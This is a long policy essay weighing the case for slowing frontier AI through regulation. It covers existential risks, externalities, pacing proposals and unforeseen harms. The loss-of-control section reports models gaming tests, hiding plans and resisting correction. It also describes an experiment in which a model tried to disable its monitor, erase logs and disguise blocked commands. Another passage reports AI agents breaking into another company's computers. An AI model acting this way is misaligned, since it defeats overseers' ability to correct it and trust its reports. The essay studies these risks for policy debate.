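# The case for slowing AI through regulation: identified existential risks, unidentified risks and the cost in innovation

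## The argument for slowing AI and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved so quickly that some of the people who build it want governments to slow its progress. Researchers, lawmakers and, since 2026, the heads of several large AI companies argue that the technology could do irreversible harm to humanity and that companies racing one another will not take enough care voluntarily. They therefore want law to hold the companies back, and they accept that this would delay medicines, products and economic growth. Other heads of AI companies, and many politicians, think the danger is exaggerated or the losses from delay would be too great, and some doubt that a slowdown is possible while rivals abroad continue.

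An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed fifty million people would be horrific but not existential, because the survivors could rebuild, while a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might count even if it killed no one. People who worry about existential risk from AI are mostly concerned with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and hardly at all with spam filters or route planners.

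Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, gives a broader definition, on which a model's actions should match human values as well as human intentions. Under the narrower definition, an aligned system could do exactly what its developer intends and still endanger everyone else. Recursive self-improvement happens when AI systems help to build more capable successors, which speeds up AI progress. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes it as under way across the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). If it continues far enough, it might produce superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) says that many leading AI companies openly aim to build superintelligence within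 a decade.

### Six premises

Advocates put the argument in different ways, but most versions come down to this:

1. Frontier AI carries credible risks of irreversible catastrophe.
2. People have identified some of these risks, and there are probably others that nobody has identified.
3. Faster development leaves less time to find these risks and reduce them.
4. Developers do not bear the full cost of a catastrophe.
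5. Law can slow development.
6. The safety gained is worth the innovation lost.

Therefore law should slow the development of frontier AI.

Premises 1 to 5 are empirical claims about how AI systems, companies and governments behave, and evidence bears on each of them. Premise 6 is a value judgment that depends partly on facts. Economists can try to measure the losses from a year's delay, but a legislature cannot determine by measurement how many delayed cures it should accept for a one-percentage-point cut in the chance of extinction. Premise 1 also contains a value judgment, in the word "credible". Two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand may still disagree about whether that is enough to justify a law.

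The second half of premise 2 is an empirical claim that nobody can support with an example, because any example would be an identified risk. Its support has to come from elsewhere, mainly from the record of earlier technologies. The argument can rely on the identified risks alone or, at least in principle, on the unidentified ones alone.

Premise 3 draws on how AI companies used to work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who observed that human researchers once worked slowly enough to leave a gap between each model and the next. People could use that gap to probe the new model, design better tests and strengthen their own computer systems. If AI takes over AI research, the gaps close, and Hammond wants companies and governments to restore them deliberately. One of the many objections collected in Grace's *Let's think about slowing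 down AI* (2022) is that safety work may be of little use until the dangerous system is close, in which case an early delay gains very little.

Premise 4 is the reason for regulating. If developers paid for all the harm they did, they would already have reason to go at the right speed. Huamani reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, thinks companies face "significant liability" and have every incentive to train their models safely, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia thinks market forces make new laws unnecessary. They have a point about ordinary harms, since a company whose model wrecks a hospital's network can expect to pay. But a company can lose no more than it is worth, so it bears a smaller share of the harm as the catastrophe gets larger, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue it.

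Premise 5 has precedents. Grace lists valuable technologies that people have slowed out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, human cloning and geoengineering. Molecular biologists organized a moratorium on early work with recombinant DNA and then wrote rules for it. In her most striking example, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. This is good evidence that law can slow a technology, but it also counts against premise 6. Governments have also held back AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had to delay the full release of another. Both cases involved finished models, however, and it is easier to stop a company from selling a model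 than to slow the research behind the next one.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, accepts premise 6 but grants that monitoring and safety cases (written arguments that a system is safe enough to use) have "significant costs". He adds, in words that Huamani quotes, that "pacing will be well worth this cost."

### Risk, Knightian uncertainty and ignorance

The word "risk" in these premises covers three quite different states of knowledge.

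In the strict sense, people face risk when they know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. A motor insurer cannot tell which of its customers will crash this year, but it can use decades of records to predict fairly exactly how many will. When people know the possible outcomes but not the probabilities, economists call this Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who separated it from risk in 1921. Two friends who start a business together know that their friendship may or may not survive it, but they cannot look up the odds. Ignorance is worse, because people do not know even the possible outcomes. A family that bought a refrigerator in 1935 could not have foreseen damage to the ozone layer, because chemists did not work out the coolant's effect on it until the 1970s.

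Most identified risks from frontier AI are cases of Knightian uncertainty. For example, researchers can describe how people might lose control of an AI system, but they disagree widely about how likely this is. Unidentified risks are cases of ignorance, because one may guess at the chance that some unknown danger exists, but nobody can assign a probability to a specific danger that hasn't been identified.

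Much existing regulation assumes, as insurers do, that risks can be calculated. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) describes how "risk-based" rules work in food safety, banking and the European Union's AI Act. The regulator decides who or what is at risk and how much risk is tolerable, assesses the risks, sorts them into categories, and concentrates on the worst. Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must estimate how likely harm is when people use a system as intended or misuse it in reasonably foreseeable ways. Fry objects that some AI technologies present deep uncertainties, in which neither the probability nor the size of the harm can be calculated. Fry writes about AI's harms in general, and especially about whose interests the categories neglect, rather than about extinction, but the objection is stronger for existential risks. A regulator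 who sorts those risks by likelihood without knowing the probabilities is guessing, and misuse that nobody has thought of is by definition not foreseeable.

### The hazard rate

Any argument about speed needs a way to add up danger over time. The usual tool is the hazard rate: the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose that the hazard rate is 0.01 a month and stays there. (The figure is an illustration, not an estimate.) The chance of getting through *t* months without a catastrophe is then e^(−0.01*t*), and the chance of a catastrophe within a year is

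1 − e^(−0.12) ≈ 0.113,

or about 11 percent. It comes out a little below 12 percent because a catastrophe in March rules out a first catastrophe in June.

If the rate changes from month to month, the sum of the monthly rates replaces 0.12. A slowdown lowers the danger only if it lowers that sum, which depends on how people use the time. If a government halves the hazard rate but developers then take two years to cover the ground they would have covered in one, the sum is 24 × 0.005 = 0.12, and the chance of catastrophe is still 11 percent. If instead the rate stays at 0.01 for six months while researchers find fixes that lower it to 0.002 for the other eighteen, the sum falls to 0.06 + 0.036 = 0.096, and the chance falls to about 9 percent.

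### Pacing, pausing and banning

To pace AI is to slow the rate at which its capabilities rise without stopping it. Amodei says that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress"; companies would take the time they need to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. The slowdown is measured against the speed AI would otherwise reach, which may be far above today's. Dean Ball, a policy writer whom Mowshowitz quotes, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than the present one. AI progress could therefore accelerate even in a country that paced it successfully. Pacing presumably sacrifices the least innovation of the ways to slow AI, but it is hard to check because nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without it.

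A pause is a temporary stop to the development of more capable AI. A ban prohibits some kind of AI, permanently or until its makers meet certain conditions. Some proposals fall between the two. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it would do this by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more open about their work and spreading power across more companies and countries. The delay would last as long as many bans, but the method is closer to pacing.

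Proposals also differ in which AI they would slow. Grace counts three things as slowing down dangerous AI: reducing the speed of AI progress in general, as a fall in funding would; moving effort from riskier work to safer work; and halting certain categories of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe. Only the first slows all AI. Most proposals aim only at the frontier and would leave a hospital free to adopt a better diagnostic program built on existing models. Slowing the frontier would still delay some ordinary products, because today's frontier model is the basis of next year's products. The frontier also moves, so a legal limit set at the level of the best model of 2023 would by now cover a large part of the industry, including firms far behind the leaders.

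### Calls to slow AI, 2022 to 2026

When Katja Grace published her essay in December 2022, slowing AI was unpopular even among people who feared that AI would kill everyone. Most of them preferred to first try designing a safe system, and Grace thought something close to a taboo had kept them from considering slowing AI down.

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. The letter drew more than 31,000 signatures, and its signatories added that they did not want "a pause on AI development in general". The laboratories did not pause. Amodei has since written that a slowdown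 made little sense at the time, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones.

Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. The statement proposed no remedy, which may help explain why the heads of three competing companies all signed it.

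On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and asked for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the Duke and Duchess of Sussex alongside Steve Bannon among the first signatories. More than 134,000 people have signed since.

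In 2026 the calls began to come from inside the companies. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that both companies called for international oversight in June, and that OpenAI wanted a body that could slow frontier development when necessary. In July AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. Altman said afterwards that the world might have to pace AI to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Late that month 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means for a slowdown, which the signatories believed did not yet exist. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab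 Employee Open Letter* stresses that this is different from asking for a slowdown. In August Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg to demand an immediate pause, and quoted their companies' earlier promises to stop if safety fell behind.

The heads of the companies began calling for a slowdown in September. On the 6th, *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believed that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. On the 12th, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, prompted by recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face break-in. He called for outside evaluators inside each company and coordination among democratic countries and, where possible, with authoritarian ones. Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk publicly backed him. President Trump dismissed the warnings the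 next day as "negative forces", according to *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (Geo News, 2026), and David Sacks, a former adviser to Trump, said that the companies' motives were not purely altruistic. Within days, Zuckerberg also publicly opposed a coordinated slowdown.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published two months later, Amodei (2026) outlines a proposed law that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still regards stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

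## The case from existential risks already identified

In his September essay, Amodei lists three dangers from AI: losing control of the systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Mass unemployment would be miserable, but societies can recover from it, so it is not an existential risk by itself. The existential case for slowing AI therefore relies on loss of control, misuse, and a danger that other writers add, that a small group could use AI to seize power and never lose it. People can describe how each of these dangers could develop from present systems into catastrophe, often with good evidence for the early steps but mostly argument for the last ones.

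### Loss of control

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines loss of control as a situation in which advanced AI systems operate outside human control and nobody has a clear path to regaining it. This could happen without anyone deciding to give up control. A bank might let AI systems approve its loans, then set its strategy, then choose its next AI systems, until no employee understood the business well enough to take back control. If most institutions did the same, humanity would lose control too.

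It could also happen because AI systems undermine the controls on them. Developers train a model by rewarding it for good results, and the model may learn a goal that earned the rewards but differs from the one they intended, such as getting a high score by any means. If the model behaves well during testing, the developers release it, and customers give it access to their computers, their money and other AI systems. A capable enough model would then have a reason to resist correction, because correction would change its goal. It might copy itself to machines outside its developer's control, or tamper with the training of its successor. Once people could no longer shut it down, their survival would depend on what it did.

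Researchers have already seen some of the early steps. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some models can tell a test from real use, and some cheat on tests of their performance and learn to hide their plans for doing so. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Brittney Ball, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises that left room for cheating. They then gave it a hard mathematical proof to complete while a monitor watched for one particular cheat. When the model could not find an honest solution, it tried to shut down the monitor and erase the log. A second AI system blocked these commands, and the model disguised them and tried again. With one prompt, it attempted to get round the blocks in 38 percent of sessions, and with a prompt that pushed it harder, the figure rose to 86 percent.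 The original model's rates were zero and 2 percent. Because the researchers set out to make a bad model, the rates don't measure how ordinary products behave. But nobody had taught the model to attack its monitor, and the attacks followed from its having learned to cheat.

The later steps have much less support. The Singapore document describes current capabilities as insufficient for a full loss of control, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds most components of the scenario only weakly plausible on present evidence. These findings are a good reason not to treat loss of control as established, but they are less reassuring about future models because the evidence comes from existing ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether today's tendencies would grow into a loss of control as models improve.

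Speed matters because people have to find a model's hidden goal before the model becomes good enough to protect it. A company that releases a model every two months has less time to test each one than a company that releases one a year. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, might eventually let researchers look for bad goals directly, but Amodei wrote in 2025 that it lagged behind AI as a whole. If each model helps to build the next, a flaw that testers miss in one generation can affect several more before anyone finds it.

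### Biological and cyber attack

A person who wants to do harm can misuse an AI even if the AI has no strange goals of its own. In the biological case, that person wants to kill a great many people but lacks the training. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, existing models can produce laboratory instructions, help troubleshoot experiments and answer technical questions. Better models could also help design the pathogen, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* cites an expert consensus that progress on such tasks is already lowering the expertise an attacker needs. The attacker would still have to make the pathogen and release it, and it would have to spread faster than governments could respond.

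It is very uncertain how much today's models actually add to the danger, because making a biological weapon takes practical work that advice alone does not accomplish. Several AI companies nevertheless added safeguards to new models in 2025, after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. Even a terrible pandemic would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild.

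Cyberattacks are certainly happening, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* describes the evidence for them as strong and the number of incidents as growing rapidly. Criminals can buy ready-made AI tools on underground marketplaces, and an AI agent finished in the top 5 percent of teams in a major cybersecurity competition in 2025, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. But it is hard to see how a cyberattack alone could end humanity's prospects. An attack on power grids and hospitals might kill many people but leave the survivors able to repair them. Cyberattacks probably matter more as part of other existential risks, such as a terrorist stealing a frontier model and removing its safeguards, or an AI system that had escaped control hijacking computers to run on. Amodei, for example, fears that within six to twelve months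 a group of misaligned agents, like those that attacked Hugging Face but more capable, could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. He puts the damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, which is far short of extinction, and expects it to grow as AI improves.

Defenders need time mainly because they have to act in so many places. An AI system may find a software flaw in an afternoon, while thousands of hospitals and water companies take months to install the repair. Vaccine factories and disease surveillance take years to build. But defenders can use AI too. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI considers this the best argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly, because people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and invent new protective measures. In the same passage, which Willison (2026) quotes, he warns that the need for defences must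 not become "an excuse for recklessness". His argument works well for software, where a defensive AI system can write the repair as well as find the flaw, but less well for biology, where a vaccine design protects nobody until people have made and distributed the doses.

### Lasting concentration of power

Tyrants have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can resist. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can leak or stall, and workers can strike. AI could remove these checks by doing their work. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes a system that might soon exist, which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, run as millions of copies, and work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. If one government or company had such a system well before anyone else, it could design weapons, watch its opponents and outmanoeuvre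 its rivals, and then use its lead to stop the others from catching up. Alignment in the narrow sense of making a system do what its operator intends would not prevent this, because the operator would be the one seizing power.

An AI-enabled tyranny would be an existential risk only if it lasted. Past tyrannies ended when the tyrant died, the army changed sides or a foreign rival won a war. AI that ran the army and secured permanent military superiority might prevent the last two, but nobody knows whether it could keep a regime stable for centuries.

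Faster AI progress increases the danger in two ways. First, it makes a lead more valuable. A company six months ahead in a slow field has a slightly better product, but the same lead might be decisive in a field that advances as far in six months as it used to in three years. Second, it leaves lawmakers further behind. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a full day to say hello. He notes that AI models could hardly write one sensible line of code four years ago and now write most of the software at the leading AI companies. Few legislatures could design and pass a new system of checks on executive power in four years.

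A slowdown could itself concentrate power, however. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, worries that an international body strong enough to restrain AI everywhere might be dangerous, especially if it also ran the only permitted AI project. He thinks it is far from obvious whether some kinds of restraint would raise or lower the risk of concentrated power. Ordinary domestic regulation worries him less, because a regulator can oversee a technology without developing it, as aviation regulators do when they certify aircraft.

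### What Amodei wants the time for

As late as January 2026, Amodei wanted only limited rules. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warned that governments can destroy economic value and coerce people who may be right to doubt the risks. He thought much stronger action might become necessary, but only if there were better evidence of imminent, concrete danger, with enough detail to write rules that could work.

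By September he believed that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly through recursive self-improvement, and he feared that this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. He saw the Hugging Face attack as a concrete example of the danger, and as more than one company's mistake, because similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

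His case for pacing depends on being able to say what the extra time would be used for, which he thinks advocates of a pause could not do in 2023. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying their alignment, he writes, felt like trying to learn human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in interesting ways, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. On his account, safety productivity, meaning how much a given amount of safety research reduces later danger, was low in 2023 and is now high. The argument is persuasive about alignment research but less so about law, because a legislature that had started work in 2023 could have drafted rules on testing or liability without misbehaving models to study, and would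 now be three years further on.

Amodei believes that one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability, if developers used them to advance alignment, could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. Brittney Ball reports the four kinds of work he has in mind:

- **Operational excellence**, which covers monitoring models, confining them to closed-off computers, and cleaning up faulty data and training exercises.
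- **Alignment**, through the way developers train their models.
- **Interpretability**, which he hopes researchers can use almost like a brain scan of an AI.
- **Testing and evaluation**, which needs a wider range of tests because more capable models get better at looking aligned while hiding problems.

He also wants time for public deliberation about how society should use the technology.

Others who want a slowdown think Amodei asks for far too little. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small will take many years. He does not believe that researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI to speed up their work. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the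 industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He argues that slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour is no use and the driver should stop. The comparison is fair if slowing down does not help developers see the dangers ahead. Amodei is betting that it will, and he may be right, but what his company has promised so far would hardly test this. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Even if every wait delayed progress by the full two weeks, 26 of them would be needed to gain one year.

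### Restraint as a way of staying safe

When Grace wrote about slowing AI in 2022, she criticized a double standard more than she argued for a particular policy. In her account, people who feared AI would spend a decade trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet dismiss slowing AI down because it meant coordinating too many people. Her own first guess about whether to try to slow some AI research was a strong "probably".

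Grace also noticed that people tend to treat any force above zero as unlimited. They count a delay as no delay at all if it cannot last forever, and they call a regulation worthless if it would miss one dangerous project. She thinks the economic pull of a new technology is usually weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, yet nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, at a time when bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans a year. Penicillin is not much of a guide to AI in 2026, which attracts more money than almost any technology in history. Her general point still applies, because a two-year delay would give people two more years, and its value depends on how they would use them.

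Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, counts restraint among three "security factors" that keep AI development safe. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how much risk a given development involves. Capability restraint is the ability to steer and hold back development when safety requires it.

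In a simple model from an earlier essay by Carlsmith, each developer has a capability frontier (the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far) and a safety range (the most powerful AI it could build and deploy safely). The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where toxic slime covers parts of the rock and releases poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly (safety progress) and a weak flashlight that helps them see it (risk evaluation). They also need to be able to stand still until they have melted the slime in front of them (capability restraint).

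The model shows why extending the safety range and evaluating risk are not enough without restraint. Suppose, in arbitrary units, that a developer's safety range is now 3 units ahead of its frontier, and that the range grows by 2 units a year while the frontier advances by 5. The gap closes by 3 units a year, so after one year the developer starts building AI that it cannot make safe. With excellent risk evaluation, the developer would know this in advance, but knowing helps only if it can stop. Poor risk evaluation makes restraint more necessary, because a developer that does not know where its safety range ends has to leave a margin.

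Carlsmith says that when people admit survival might require significant restraint but still oppose it, their position for those scenarios amounts to "our plan is to die". This is a little unfair. Someone could think such scenarios realistic and still believe that attempting restraint would do more harm in all the others, for instance by handing the lead to an authoritarian state. Carlsmith accepts that restraint can do net harm, and he disagrees with advocates who would abandon technical safety work for it. He most firmly supports "building the brakes", so that governments have the option to slow AI if the evidence gets worse.

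### Why companies are unlikely to be careful enough

A sufficiently dangerous AI would not need to be banned, because nobody would want to build it. Grace compares it to a machine that sprays filth in its owner's eyes. The problem arises when the danger is uncertain or distant, so that developers can still profit from building a risky AI.

Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. As an illustration, suppose that a company worth $1 trillion can earn an extra $10 billion by releasing a model three months early, and that the early release adds one chance in 10,000 of a catastrophe costing the world $1,000 trillion. The expected loss to the world is $100 billion, ten times the company's gain. But the company can lose only the $1 trillion it is worth, so its own expected loss is $100 million, and it releases the model even if everyone there means well and judges the risk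 correctly.

Competition makes this worse. If the company waits and its rivals do not, it gives up the whole $10 billion and removes only part of the danger. Carlsmith points out that a leading company can "burn" its lead by using the time to work on safety, but only for as long as the lead lasts, and that a company that drops out of the race leaves the less cautious ones in it. He regards solving such coordination problems as one of the basic functions of a state. He thinks a company that takes a meaningful risk of killing everyone should have to produce a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and that a neutral third party should have to approve it before the company proceeds.

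Companies do take some precautions that cost them money. OpenAI delayed its Astra model in September to strengthen the safeguards, according to Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. Amodei believes competition can reward companies for being careful. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is sceptical of industry self-regulation. He thinks technology "bends toward money", and notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while its head called for a slowdown. The externality argument is that companies will take too few precautions, so the delay and the recruiting don't refute it.

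A more serious difficulty is that developers do not capture all the gains either, since customers and patients also benefit from a better model. If three months' earlier access were worth $150 billion to them, the early release in the example would be good for the world despite the risk. The externality argument therefore justifies a slowdown only if outsiders' losses exceed their gains. They may well do so because the possible losses include extinction, but that depends on how likely extinction is.

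### More safety spending at the same speed

Even if AI is dangerous and companies are too careless, it does not follow that anyone should slow AI down. In Carlsmith's model, a developer can also keep its capability frontier inside its safety range by extending that range faster, rather than by slowing the frontier. A government could tax AI companies to pay for safety research, or require them to do more of it, and let capabilities advance at full speed. If that worked, the public would get the same safety without waiting longer for new medicines.

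Whether more spending on safety would work depends on how far money can replace time. Suppose a safety programme would take 24 months with its present staff. Half of that time goes on work that more people could share, and half on experiments that must be done in sequence because each depends on the result of the last. Tripling the staff would cut the shared half from 12 months to 4, and the total to 16. Even an unlimited budget could not cut the total below 12. If dangerous capabilities were due in ten months, no amount of spending would finish the programme in time, but tripling the spending and delaying those capabilities by six months would be just enough.

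Much alignment research seems to be sequential. Researchers cannot study a model before it exists, and finding out how it behaves over months of use takes months. Experienced people are scarce, and a field that grows too fast may fill up with work that only looks like safety research. AI systems that do research could relieve the shortage and speed up the steps, but they would also speed up capabilities research, and Carlsmith argues that even if AI does nearly all the alignment work, the amount of time it has still matters. Amodei has long favoured investment in safety, and says his company has always devoted a substantial part of its effort to it. He now thinks the risks require "not just investing in risk prevention" but also slower AI progress, so that prevention can keep up.

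Spending is more effective against misuse. A government can fund vaccine factories, disease surveillance and software repairs at the same time, and these would protect people whichever company's model an attacker used. More spending might do much of what a slowdown would, if it started early enough. Research spending does little to prevent concentration of power, which requires laws and political agreement that don't yet exist.

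A government that required enough safety work would probably slow AI down, even if it meant to keep development at full speed. AI companies have a limited supply of chips and skilled staff, so a rule that made them devote a third of both to safety would leave less for building the next model.

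## The case from risks not yet identified

A government that would rather pay for safety than slow AI down can fund vaccine factories or hire people to look for hidden goals in models, but it cannot buy a defence against a danger that nobody has described. Slowing AI down might help against almost any danger, even an unidentified one, because people who adopt a technology slowly have longer to notice that something is wrong before they depend on it.

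One can argue for slowing AI without naming a specific danger. New technologies have often done serious harm that nobody predicted. Frontier AI is new, changes quickly and has uses in almost every kind of work, so it will probably do such harm too, and some of it might be irreversible. People are more likely to discover these harms in time if AI develops more slowly. This argument is hard to refute because nobody can prove that no unidentified risks remain. For the same reason, it is hard to say how much innovation to give up to guard against them.

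### Harms that people discovered late

The refrigerator coolants that damaged the ozone layer were introduced as a safety measure. Early refrigerators ran on gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. Around 1930 American chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were neither poisonous nor flammable, and manufacturers later also used them in spray cans and foam. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found CFCs in the air over the Atlantic. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that sunlight high in the atmosphere would break the molecules apart and free their chlorine, which destroys ozone. They expected a gradual loss, but in 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring, which nobody had predicted.

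Nuclear weapons are a more worrying case, because experts had studied them so closely. Physicists built the first ones in 1945, and governments spent decades working out what a nuclear war would do. But researchers didn't describe nuclear winter until 1982 and 1983, and by that time the United States and the Soviet Union had tens of thousands of warheads. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would block enough sunlight to ruin harvests in countries that no bomb had hit. Scientists still disagree about how severe it would be, but it may be the main way a nuclear war could threaten humanity's survival.

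CFCs and nuclear weapons existed before anyone understood all the ways they were dangerous. Other dangers become possible only when technology advances. A panel of scientists in 1930 could not have listed nuclear weapons or engineered pandemics among the threats to humanity, because nobody had discovered fission or learned to edit genes. A slowdown helps more when the danger is a hidden flaw in an existing system, because researchers can use the time to look for it. If the danger will come from a capability that does not exist yet, a slowdown postpones it, and people are safer only if they get better at noticing and handling surprises in the meantime.

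Speed also affects how much damage people do before they notice it. Suppose a harm takes ten years of use to become noticeable. If use of the technology doubles every five years, it will have grown fourfold by then, but if it doubles every year, it will have grown about a thousandfold. AI can spread faster than refrigerators did, because factories had to build each refrigerator, whereas a company can give a new AI model to all its customers in an afternoon.

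These histories make it very likely that frontier AI will do some unforeseen harm, but they are much weaker evidence that the harm will be existential. CFCs and nuclear winter are famous because the surprises were bad, and few people write histories of technologies that turned out to have no hidden dangers. Governments also acted fairly quickly on CFCs. In 1987, two years after the ozone hole over Antarctica was reported, they agreed to cut production by about half. In 1990 they agreed to end it, and the ozone layer is now recovering.

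### Bostrom's urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. He adds that a technology cannot be un-invented once it has been invented.

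Bostrom illustrates how a black ball might have turned up by imagining that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. When Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he did not know that a bomb would take several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. If a bomb had been easy to make, a government could have tried to ban nuclear physics, but it could hardly have explained the ban without revealing the secret. Students would eventually have worked out the method for themselves, and anyone with a grudge could then have destroyed a city.

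Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis says that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing what nearly everyone wants to prevent, countries have no dependable way to solve global coordination problems, and a few people would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly themselves. Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts longer than a decade. That is well short of an existential catastrophe, though he mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis that would require one. He considers it an open question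 whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

It is unclear whether humanity has avoided drawing a black ball through luck or because black balls are rare. If humanity has made 10,000 important inventions (the number is a guess) without drawing one, a statistician would normally infer that black balls make up fewer than about 3 in 10,000. But this inference assumes that a stirrup and a gene editor are equally likely to be black balls, and recent inventions are far more powerful than old ones. It also has a survivorship problem, because a civilization that had drawn a black ball might not have survived to count its inventions.

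The urn is a less direct argument for slowing down than it first appears. If each important invention has one chance in 1,000 of being black, the chance of at least one black ball in 100 draws is

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.095,

or about 9.5 percent, whether people make the draws in ten years or fifty. Drawing more slowly lowers that figure only if people use the time to inspect the balls or to prepare for a black one. Bostrom's own remedy is much stronger preventive policing and global governance, and in some of his scenarios the surveillance would have to be in place before the invention. A slowdown might give governments time to build such a system, but they would then have much of the machinery that a lasting tyranny needs.

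### Ord's estimate for unforeseen risks

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six, including risks that nobody has thought of yet. *Critical review of The Precipice* breaks this down into roughly ten percentage points for unaligned AI and three for engineered pandemics, with most of the rest coming from "unforeseen" and "other" man-made risks. Ord gave the unforeseen risks a chance of 1 in 30, the same as engineered pandemics and about 33 times his figure for nuclear war. He argued that a panel of scientists in 1930 would have missed most of the risks in his book, and he saw no reason to think that today's list is complete.

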